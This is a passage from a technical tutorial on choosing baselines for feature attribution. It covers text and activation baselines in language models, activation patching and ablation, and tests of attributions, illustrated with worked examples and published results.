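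The tests for both methods evaluate only the final scores. An analyst can check the realism of the intermediate images separately by applying the distance and retraining checks for baselines to points along the path. If retrained copies of the model give similar outputs at both ends of the path but not in between, the total attribution is reliable but its division among the features is not.

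## Choosing baselines for text and for the internal activations of language models

The baselines so far have mostly been lists of measurements or pixels, where it makes sense to ask what a zero stands for. Text has no numerical values until a model assigns them. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers then compute further lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns these into a logit for each class or possible next token.

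Training sets the numbers in an embedding, and none of them has a unit or a meaning of its own. An embedding of all zeros isn't a word, and neither is the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad". An empty text doesn't help either, because IG needs a baseline embedding for every position in the explained text. (IG scores each number in an embedding, and analysts usually add these up to get one score per token.)

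### The usual text baselines

| Baseline | Why this output rather than the output for... | Does such input occur in training? |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero embeddings | blank vectors? | No |
| Padding tokens | filler? | Yes, but models normally ignore it |
| Mask tokens | a text whose words are hidden? | In some models, though seldom for a whole text |
| Tokens from other texts | a mixture of other texts? | The tokens do, but many of the mixtures don't |
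| A minimally changed sentence | that other sentence? | It plausibly could |

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the all-zero embedding as a baseline on the grounds that unimportant words tend to have short vectors. They used it for a network that translates English into German, setting every embedding to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The German word "morgen" then got most of its score from "morning", the word it translates.

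The argument about short vectors is weaker for most current language models, because their layers rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. In a common version, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers becomes

$$n(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}, \qquad \text{so that } n(\alpha x) = n(x) \text{ for any } \alpha > 0.$$

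Halving an embedding's length therefore leaves the input to the first attention layer unchanged. It also doubles the slope of $n$, so gradients can become very large near the zero baseline.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined why LLaMA-3.2, a small open language model, continued a description of a person with the word "liberal". The length of the plain gradient highlighted "Columbia" in the prompt, but integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gave disproportionately high scores to the first few tokens. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on these tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "attention sinks", the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the earliest positions whatever they contain.

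They conclude that IG performs poorly for large language models, but their benchmark supports this only for some models. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell, where a larger fall is better. On one set of passages, it fell by 0.77 with IG and by 1.35 with the plain gradient for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA. For Qwen2.5 of the same size, IG did slightly better than the plain gradient, at 1.80 against 1.73, and for the larger Gemma-3 model the two tied. IG always started from zero, so the results don't show how it would do with a real text as its baseline.

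The zero baseline also causes numerical errors. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) computed feature attributions for a model's uncertainty, measured from 0 to 1, when answering medical questions. In four artificial cases, scores relative to a zero baseline missed the correct total by a median of 0.64. The error was 0.07 with other training prompts as baselines and 0.01 with a closely matched prompt.

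Padding tokens bring short texts up to the same length as longer ones so that a model can process them together. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that training leaves the padding embedding unadjusted, so it may by chance lie close to some words and far from others. The paper prefers the mask token, which models like BERT learn to replace with a suitable word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output was 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. For a single mask token the output was 1.36, and for a single padding token it was 1.40, so neither was close to neutral.

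BERT's training hides only a small share of the words in a text, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unusual for it. An all-mask baseline suits masked diffusion language models better, because they generate text by starting from masked positions and filling them in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token in such a model is a learned state of "no information at this position", and that autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no equivalent. This is a good argument for using the mask token as the baseline. The paper also describes the path from the mask embedding to the word embedding as familiar from training, but only its two ends are, because the points between them aren't tokens.

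Replacement tokens taken from other texts have their own meanings. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, explained why a BERT classifier rated the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When "practice" replaced "plot" and "brief" replaced "confusing", the probability of "negative" was 0.51. Restoring only "plot" lowered it to 0.03. This comparison attributes the large drop to "plot", although "practice" may have raised the probability in the first place.

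Lu multiplies the output for each replacement by a weight, which is low when the replacement word on its own makes the classifier confident. The weights improved the results on Lu's tests, but they can give a word a nonzero score even when replacing it doesn't change the output. For example, if the output is 0.8 with both the original word and a replacement whose weight is 0.5, the original word scores $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Lu also trained the language model that proposes replacements on the classifier's datasets. This brought the replacements closer to the data and improved the results without creating the same problem.

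### Changing one detail

Using a minimally changed sentence as the baseline gives the most specific comparison. If the baseline for "The film was not good" is "The film was not bad", the scores measure the effect of replacing "bad" with "good". Every other token is the same in both sentences and scores zero, including "not", even though it reverses the meaning of both.

The two texts also need the same number of tokens, which can be a serious problem. Achara and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about fictional diseases, with and without a decisive test result. In one pair, adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To apply IG, they had to fit the question without the result to the length of the question with it. This could drop or repeat tokens, and it left padding that the model processed like text. Compared with this fitted version, the question with the test result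 had an uncertainty 0.003 higher.

The IG scores added up to 0.003, so a completeness check did not reveal a problem. Across four pairs, fitting the baseline changed the difference being attributed by 0.20 to 0.54. Achara and colleagues recommend running the baseline text both normally and in its fitted form before interpreting any scores. Writing a pair with equal numbers of tokens is simpler, where possible.

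### Tests with planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared text baselines in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, in a setting where they knew which tokens mattered. They inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, each label had its own token. In one harder version, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together, and in another it depended on their order.

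Classifiers trained on a mixture of original and altered texts got almost every new text with planted tokens right. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did no better than chance on them, so the planted tokens had to be what the first group relied on. Bastings and colleagues then measured the share of planted tokens that came top in each ranking. For BERT, with scores computed on the logits, the results were:

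| Method | Short reviews, one token | Long reviews, one token | Comments, one token | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero embeddings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| IG, padding tokens | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IG, mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Length of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The mask token was the best of the three baselines overall, but the plain gradient, which has no baseline, did much better than any of them. The test only required finding an influential word, which the gradient can do without dividing up a difference between outputs. On an LSTM, IG with a zero baseline found the single planted token at least 99% of the time. BERT rescales its embeddings before the first layer, which may partly explain the difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

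In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) ranked the baselines differently. Their model, a relative of BERT, rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They removed the highest-scoring words and recorded the change in the rating. The choice of baseline made little difference, but the mask token was consistently the worst. Zero embeddings, padding and the average embedding did about equally well. The researchers chose zero embeddings because the model's output for them was usually the closest to zero.

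The planted words are stronger evidence because Bastings and colleagues knew the right answer. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the mask token isn't a safe default for every model of this type.

Tests that remove words also have to specify what, if anything, replaces them. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention weights as an explanation for a Llama-3.2 model that judges how two sentences are related. They kept the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. The kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion, but only 42.6% of the time with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two figures were nearly identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

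### The same choice inside the model

When two prompts differ in one word, that word gets the entire input attribution. The activations at later positions can also differ, so researchers can ask which internal components carry the difference to the output. These components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions, and blocks that process each position separately. Researchers call a set of components and connections that performs a particular task a circuit.

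Consider two prompts that differ in a single name:

- "Anna and Tom were at a party. Tom handed a glass to"
- "Anna and Tom were at a party. Anna handed a glass to"

The natural next word is "Anna" for the first prompt and "Tom" for the second. Let the output be the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", and suppose it is 3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. The standard way to measure a component's effect is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

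- Run the first prompt and save all the activations.
- Run the second prompt and save its activations too.
- Run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt. Then let the rest of the computation continue and record the change in output.

Patching a component's activation from the second prompt into the first tests whether the component is necessary for the original answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

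Researchers can also replace the activation with something other than its value on a second prompt. To compare the options, suppose one head's activation is a single number $h$, which is 5 for the first prompt and 3 for the second. For the first prompt, let the output be $2(h - 4) + 1$, where the 1 comes from the rest of the model. For the second, let it be $2(h - 4) - 1$. Suppose also that $h$ averages 1 over ordinary text. Replacing $h$ in the first prompt gives:

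| Replacement | New value of $h$ | Output | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −7 | 10 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 1 | −5 | 8 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Value on the second prompt | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Optimised constant | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Zero replacement, or zero ablation, compares the head with a head whose output is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral activation. In this example, a zero output acts as strong evidence for "Tom". The model's output falls to −7, well below the −3 it gives when "Tom" is the right answer, so the head's effect of 10 exceeds the difference of 6 between the prompts.

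Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the chosen texts and keeps what they have in common. Averaging over the two prompts removes the information about who handed over the glass. Averaging over ordinary text also removes anything the head contributes to all prompts of this kind, so the effect is four times as large. As with baseline distributions, a description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it states which texts were averaged.

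Using the activation from another prompt is often called resample ablation. With the second prompt above, the question is why the model prefers "Anna" when Tom hands over the glass, compared with when Anna does. The head accounts for 4 of the difference of 6, and the rest of the model for 2. Some researchers instead draw the other prompt at random from a pool, as *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes. The question is then less specific, and a single draw can be as unrepresentative as a single random baseline.

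Optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* credits to Li and Janson (2024), replaces an activation with the constant that least reduces the model's performance. In the example, if both prompts are equally common, the best constant is 4, by symmetry. In a less symmetrical case, it may differ from the mean. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can reduce performance less than the best constant on the data used to choose it. The remaining drop in performance shows how much the model needs the activation to vary with the prompt, but it doesn't compare the prompt with any particular alternative.

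### Choosing the other prompt

The prompt that supplies the activations determines what a patching experiment can show. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) restores a model's answer by inserting attention-head activations from a matching "donor" prompt. It then repeats this with a donor that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. If the answer still returns, the heads must carry something more general than the specific tokens. As a further control, it patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

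One could do the same with the party example, using "Maria and Paul were at a party. Paul handed a glass to" as the other prompt. If inserting the head's activation from this prompt does not change the model's preference for "Anna", the head probably carries the pattern of who gives and who receives rather than the names.

A large model has too many connections to patch one at a time, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Hanna and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients (EAP-IG) in 2024. It multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the gradient averaged over points between them. In the example, the gradient is always 2, so the estimate for the head is $(5 - 3) \times 2 = 4$, which is exact because the output is linear in $h$. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance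 on the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits.

EAP-IG needs the user to supply the contrast. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare the circuits of autoregressive and masked diffusion models. The paper changes the meaning of the visible text in the same way for both, so that differences between the circuits don't come from different contrasts. Hiding the relevant words with mask tokens would have been easy for the diffusion models, but the autoregressive models have no such token.

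*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does use a masked baseline when it applies IG to the activations of a layer. The baseline activations come from a run in which mask tokens replace the whole prompt while the partly written answer stays the same. This suits the paper's aim of measuring how each prompt token pushes the model towards or away from its answer. It would be a poor way to find out how the model distinguishes Anna from Tom, because it removes the rest of the prompt along with the name.

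### How much the replacement matters

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) searched for attention heads that help language models handle other languages, replacing activations with their means, and then repeated its tests with zeros. Zero ablation was harsher and gave more variable results. In one Llama model, keeping only a control group of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved much of the accuracy, even though removing those heads did far less harm than removing the circuit. The paper attributes this to zeroing the other heads, which can remove interference as well as useful information. Good performance with everything else at zero is therefore weak evidence that the intact model relies on the remaining heads.

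Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that different replacements can also lead to different circuits for the same model and task. Such circuits don't necessarily compute different things. In their own experiment, they kept the task fixed, copying a token from earlier in the text, and varied how common the tokens were. The 75 circuits they extracted from five small models contained different connections, but a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. If two replacements produce two circuits, it makes sense to test each circuit with the other replacement before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.

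### Real prompts and real activations

Language has no physical states like those of the atmosphere or a heart, so the closest equivalents of a physically meaningful baseline are a prompt that a person could have written and an activation that some real prompt produces. The second prompt about Anna and Tom provides both, and anyone can read it to see what the comparison is. The mean activation of 4 is not a baseline of either kind, because the head's activation is 5 for one prompt and 3 for the other. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* objects to both zero and mean ablation because they can take the model far from activations that actually occur.

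A model can also produce real activations from unrealistic text, such as the words of the party prompt in random order, but few people would know how to interpret a comparison with that text.

Even when both prompts are sensible, the patched run mixes activations from the two. One head has its activation from the prompt in which Anna hands over the glass, while the other components at its layer still have theirs from the prompt in which Tom does. There may be no prompt that produces this combination, just as no rectangle has the length and width of one rectangle and the area of a larger one.

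## Testing the choice of baseline

Nobody knows how much each feature of an input "really" contributed to a network's output, so we can't check an attribution against a correct answer. Tests can still catch particular mistakes. The quickest take seconds and catch calculation errors, while the most demanding require retraining the model or knowing the equations of the system it approximates. Tests can't determine which comparison the user wanted to make.

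### Adding up the scores

The first check is completeness, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With IG, this check shows whether the calculation used enough points. For example, $f(x) = \min(10x, 1)$ has a gradient of 10 up to $x = 0.1$ and 0 after that, where the function is flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score should be 1. If we divide the path from baseline to input into 4 equal steps and take the gradient at the middle of each, every point is on the flat part and the score is 0. With 7 steps the score is 1.43, and with 20 it is 1.

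*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels and colleagues) suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output. It is safer to compare it with the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. In the climate experiment, the network's estimates for 2022 and 2025 were 15.4 °C and 15.7 °C, so a gap of 0.2 °C would be only about 1% of the output but two thirds of the difference to explain. If the gap doesn't shrink with more points, the cause is probably a bug, such as attributing a logit but comparing the total with a difference in probabilities.

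With enough points, IG guarantees a small gap for any layer, just as it does for any baseline, so a small gap doesn't show that an explanation is reasonable. Cui and Fan, who judge attributions by this gap, applied IG to layers at different depths of their object detector. They found small gaps at every depth and concluded that the explanations from all the layers are reasonable, even though the heatmaps from early layers looked much less meaningful.

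Some methods pass the check by construction. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, take the change in output at each step along the path and give pixel $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that pixel and $\tau$ is a setting. The shares always sum to 1, so the scores have the correct total even with a single step. If $\tau$ is extremely large, every pixel gets practically the same score, including pixels that the model ignores, and the check still finds nothing wrong. (The setting that Myana and colleagues found effective, $\tau = 3$, is far from this extreme.)

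### Trying other defensible baselines

The next step is to repeat the attribution with other baselines that fit the same question. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a pulse of 100 has a higher risk score than a healthy adult. The model adds 1 to the score for each degree and 0.1 for each beat per minute. Healthy adults differ, so the doctor tries three:

| Healthy adult used as baseline | Difference to explain | Score of temperature | Score of pulse |
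|---|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C, pulse 70 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 36.6 °C, pulse 60 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 36.8 °C, pulse 80 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The doctor can rely on the finding that both features raise the patient's score, because it holds under all three baselines. Which feature matters more depends on which healthy adult is used as the baseline. If the doctor also used a patient with hypothermia as a baseline and got very different scores, they wouldn't count against the first three results, because the doctor would be asking a different question.

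Kim and colleagues measured how the choice of baseline affects a standard test score. They explained a ResNet18 network's classifications of 500 ImageNet photographs using three baselines: an image of zeros (black), the mean colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph.

The score is the one they used to compare paths, the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test. Deletion replaces the pixels in order of importance and averages the network's confidence along the way, so a low result is good. Insertion starts with all the pixels replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high result is good. The combined scores were:

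| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided IG follows a path that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, while Spectral IG, by Kim and colleagues, adds coarse patterns first. Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles ordinary IG's score, a bigger gain than switching to Guided IG with the zero baseline. The baseline also changes how the methods rank. Guided IG scores well above ordinary IG with a zero baseline but below it with a blurred one, and it beats Spectral IG when the baseline is the mean colour.

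Kim and colleagues regard the small spread of Spectral IG's test scores across baselines, 0.03 compared with 0.15 for ordinary IG, as a sign of robustness. But two very different heatmaps can get the same test score, and a method that ignored the baseline would have no spread at all. Someone who chose a baseline to express a particular question would have reason to worry if a different baseline gave the same attributions.

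The test has to fill in the pixels it removes, and how it fills them can favour one baseline over another, so we also can't conclude from the first row that a blurred copy is the best baseline for IG.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

Insertion and deletion tests replace the removed pixels with other values, because a network can't run on an image with missing pixels. These replacement values act as a second baseline.

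With a linear model, we can work out exactly what the replacement does. If the test changes $x_i$ to $r_i$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. That is the score IG gives feature $i$ when $r$ is the baseline, so the output falls fastest if we remove features in the order given by that attribution. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 4)$, where the output is 7:

| Replacement values | Outputs if $x_1$ goes first | Outputs if $x_2$ goes first | IG scores with these values as baseline |
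|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4, then 0 | 3, then 0 | 3 and 4 |
| (0, 3) | 4, then 3 | 6, then 3 | 3 and 1 |

An attribution that ranks $x_2$ first does better on the test when the replacement is zeros, while one that ranks $x_1$ first does better with the other replacement. Using this test to choose between the two baselines will therefore select whichever one the test uses as its replacement.

Picard and colleagues prove a related result for linear models in general. When removed features are set to zero, IG with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input, and two methods that blank out parts of the input (Occlusion and RISE) do best on both tests, because they all rank features by $w_i x_i$. They also conclude that a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features favours the plain gradient, which ranks features by $w_i$.

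This second proof has the order backwards. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by $0.5\,w_i$, so the output is lowest when the features with the *smallest* weights are replaced first. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, not on the feature values, so the two replacements still have different best rankings.

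Their experiments show that the problem is at least as serious in deep networks. They used 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies, to evaluate 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier. The ranking of attribution methods on the deletion test changed greatly depending on which replacement they used.

The ranking was much more stable on the insertion test, but this is because the test mostly rewards methods that make the image resemble the training data within a few steps. The test starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still unlike the training data. The deletion test starts from a real photograph and gets most of its score from images that are still fairly similar to the training data. When Picard and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer, a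 different type of network, the insertion ranking was less stable as well.

Picard and colleagues subtracted one score from the other for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement. Kim and colleagues say that the subtraction cancels distortions caused by altering the images, and Blücher and colleagues had proposed the same difference in 2024 as a way to get consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues think the earlier study found more stability because it lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

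To fix this, they fill the gaps with the image mentioned earlier, which they design to bring the features in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. They fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average across the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear. The resulting image differs for every network.

They decided against filling the gaps with a generative model because it may put back what the test removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the test removes the snow, but the generative model may fill the gap with more snow.

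The designed image makes the test more realistic but does not remove the circularity. The argument for linear models holds for any fixed replacement, so an attribution that used the designed image as its baseline would have an advantage.

Older results fit this pattern. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues used IG with several baselines to rank the pixels in 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour or with blurred pixels. Baselines made of training images or uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also used blurring. In another version of the test, they covered a box around the centre of mass of each heatmap. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random heatmap, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

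Once the question has determined the baseline $x'$, a removal test is more useful if it replaces the highest-scoring features with their values in $x'$. The test then measures how far the output moves from $f(x)$ toward $f(x')$. If replacing a few features produces most of that change, the ranking is a good summary of this comparison, though the test can't show that the comparison was the right one.

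Insertion and deletion tests also check only the order of the features and ignore the size of their scores, as Myana and colleagues point out. If two features have 60% and 40% of the total, squaring their scores changes the shares to 69% and 31% but leaves the test result the same. Good results therefore don't support a statement like "this region accounts for 60% of the difference".

Features that work only in combination cause another difficulty. Cui and Fan compare them to the parents of a child, who are both necessary for the child to exist. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with zeros as the replacement, the output drops to 0 whichever feature is replaced first, so the test can't distinguish scores of one half each from scores of 1 and 0.

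### Retraining on altered data

A network may do badly on a photograph with grey patches just because it has never seen one. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a test called Remove and Retrain. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new network can learn to ignore the grey patches. Spectral IG did best in this test. When Kim and colleagues removed half the pixels according to its scores, accuracy dropped to about 30%.

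But the retrained network doesn't have to use the same features as the original. Sturmfels and colleagues explain this with two highly correlated features. In the extreme case, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both always equal the label, and the model returns $x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and is still right every time, so it looks as if the attribution had picked an irrelevant feature.

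An incorrect attribution that gives all the credit to $x_2$ gets the same result. The reverse test, which trains a new model on only the top feature, doesn't distinguish the two attributions either, because both new models are perfect.

The test can even give the less faithful attribution a better score. Suppose the original model relies mainly on $x_1$ and its near-copy $x_2$, and a little on a third feature that carries separate information. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. But a new model limited to two features will probably do better with $x_1$ and the third feature.

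Retraining therefore measures how much information a set of features contains, which is the right test for someone who wants to build a smaller model. Because this is a property of the data, it is weaker evidence about what the original model does, as with the particle physicists' retraining results. In an air pollution forecasting example from Higgs and colleagues, a few inputs received about 80% of the credit, and a network retrained on them alone did about as well as the original. They caution that such a result doesn't show that the attribution is physically realistic.

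### Comparing the scores with known physics

For a few systems, scientists know the equations that the network is supposed to imitate and can calculate what its scores ought to be. Higgs and colleagues did this for the Lorenz-63 system. Their network forecasts the state 0.25 time units ahead. The equations give the true forecast $F(x)$ for the same interval, and also the rate at which forecast variable $o$ responds to starting variable $i$:

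$$J_{oi}(x) = \frac{\partial F_o(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Meteorologists call this the tangent-linear model. Higgs and colleagues put these true derivatives into the formulas of three families of methods, where the network's own gradients would normally go:

| Physical benchmark | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $J_{oi}(x)$ | Plain gradient |
| State-weighted | $x_i\, J_{oi}(x)$ | Gradient×Input, LRP |
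| Path-integrated | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 J_{oi}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$ | IG, Shapley values |

The third benchmark doesn't require extrapolation because the equations apply to every state, including those on the straight line that the system never visits. The network has to extrapolate to those states.

The test compared the network's scores with each benchmark at 500 states. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives 4,500 scores per method. The sizes of a method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the benchmark for its own family, excluding the LRP variant that passes on only positive contributions at one layer. Against a benchmark from another family, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

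A scientist who tested IG against the true sensitivities would therefore conclude that it had failed, even though it had measured a different quantity almost perfectly. The signs of the scores distinguish the families less clearly. After Higgs and colleagues excluded the smallest quarter of the benchmark values, signs agreed in 90 to 100% of cases within a family and in 65 to 76% across families.

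High agreement within a family shows that the network responds to changes along the path much as the real system would. It doesn't show that the baseline was well chosen, because the formulas for IG and its benchmark both contain $x'$ and can give similar scores even when the comparison with $x'$ is uninteresting. Repeating the calculation for several baselines could identify those where the network's scores depart from the physics, presumably because the network extrapolates badly. Higgs and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

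Surprisingly, the agreement was worst inside the two lobes, where the network's forecasts are most accurate, and better in the corridor between them, where the forecasts are less accurate. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. In the corridor, a small difference in the starting state can send the system to the other lobe, so a network with the wrong derivatives would make large errors, which training would correct. Inside a lobe, errors grow slowly, and many wrong sets of derivatives still produce a good forecast.

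This small network shows that an accurate model can have unrealistic attributions. It is only one example, though, and the rank correlation between forecast error and the local dynamics was fairly weak (0.23).

The corridor is also a problem for a popular stability test, which penalizes a method if a tiny change to the input changes the scores a lot. Myana and colleagues report that their method is on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one. Stability is a sensible aim for photographs, since an invisible change shouldn't move the explanation from one object to another. But in the corridor, a tiny change alters what happens next, so a faithful explanation should change with it. An attribution that gave every feature an equal share of the same total would be very stable, but it wouldn't show the user which features mattered.

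Most systems, unlike Lorenz-63, don't have exact equations to test against. The equations in a weather model only approximate the atmosphere, so they can provide a useful comparison but not the correct answer. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons, though both are of sensitivities rather than attributions relative to a baseline. In the first, the same narrow band of moisture was the main cause of the storm Xynthia's strengthening in both an AI weather model and a conventional one. In the second, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

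### Comparing methods, and maps that look right

A baseline can change the scores as much as a method can, so two methods should be compared only on the same baseline. When Kim and colleagues compared paths, the one from a blurred image to a sharp one scored 0.312, about twice as much as ordinary IG from a black image. But with a blurred baseline, ordinary IG scored 0.304 in the experiment with 500 photographs, so nearly all of the blurred path's apparent advantage can come from its baseline.

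Attribution methods can disagree considerably, and Koenen and Wright trace this disagreement largely to baselines. In a study by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. When a method has an implicit baseline, a fair comparison uses that baseline for the other methods too. For example, Gradient×Input should be compared with IG using a zero baseline.

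If several baselines pass the tests, choosing the one whose heatmap highlights what a person would look at can mislead, because the network may rely on something else. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits, setting the brightness of each image's top left corner to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector traced the digits and looked far more convincing, even though it uses no information about the network.

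Some automated tests build in the same preference. Myana et al. and Kim et al. both check whether the highest scores fall on the object in the photograph. For the digit network, the edge detector would pass this check even though a faithful heatmap would fail it.

A better safeguard is to compute the same heatmap for an untrained copy of the network. If the two maps look alike, they may show little more than the difference between the input and the baseline. Even this test can mislead. In another set of altered digits, Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over each image and used the brightness of the noise to encode the digit. The maps for an accurate network and an untrained one looked the same, although the accurate network was using the noise.

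The corner patch also shows how a baseline can hide a shortcut from an analyst. For the digit 0, the formula gives the patch a brightness of 0, so it is black. With a black baseline, IG therefore gives the corner a score of zero in every image of a 0, and only the digit's strokes can receive credit. The heatmap would look normal, and the analyst would miss the shortcut. With training images as baselines, the corner can receive credit because it is brighter in most of those images.

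## What the result allows one to conclude, and how to report it

Even an attribution that passes every test supports only a claim of this form: relative to this baseline, and according to this model and method, these features account for this much of the difference in output. Leaving out any part of that statement makes a stronger claim, which the scores usually don't support.

### A loan application

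Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default, in percent, as

$$f = 40 \times \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}} + 3 \times \text{late payments},$$

with debt and income in thousands of dollars. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. An applicant at 30% asks why their risk is higher than that of someone the lender accepted. The table gives the baseline Shapley values for that comparison and for a second one, with a typical applicant.

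| | Applicant | Accepted applicant | Score | Typical applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 12 | 13.2 | 25 | 4.5 |
| Income | 50 | 60 | 2.8 | 40 | −5.5 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 6.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Predicted risk, and total of the scores | 30 | 8 | 22 | 28 | 2 |

The answer to the applicant's question is, "This model predicts that your risk is 22 percentage points higher than that of an accepted applicant with 12,000 dollars of debt, an income of 60,000 dollars and no late payments. Baseline Shapley values attribute 13.2 of these points to debt, 6 to late payments and 2.8 to income." The answer should name the method because IG divides the same total slightly differently, with 13.1 points for debt and 2.9 for income.

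### What the scores don't show

A feature that matches its baseline value always scores zero, but a feature can also score zero when the values differ and the model uses it. Suppose a shop sells in two countries, coded 0 and 1, and its fraud model returns 1 if the card and the delivery address are from different countries. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is the card's country and $x_2$ is the address's. If both features are 1 in the order and 0 in the baseline, the model returns 0 for both the order and the baseline. Changing either feature of the order alone would make the model return 1, but IG and the baseline Shapley value give each feature a score of 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel.

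Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, note that because of such cancellation, a zero IG score doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. They don't claim that cancellation is common. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature gets a SHAP score of zero and an irrelevant one gets the largest score. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction. An irrelevant feature can still get a score because it can affect the output for other inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example for regression and describes such scores as misleading.

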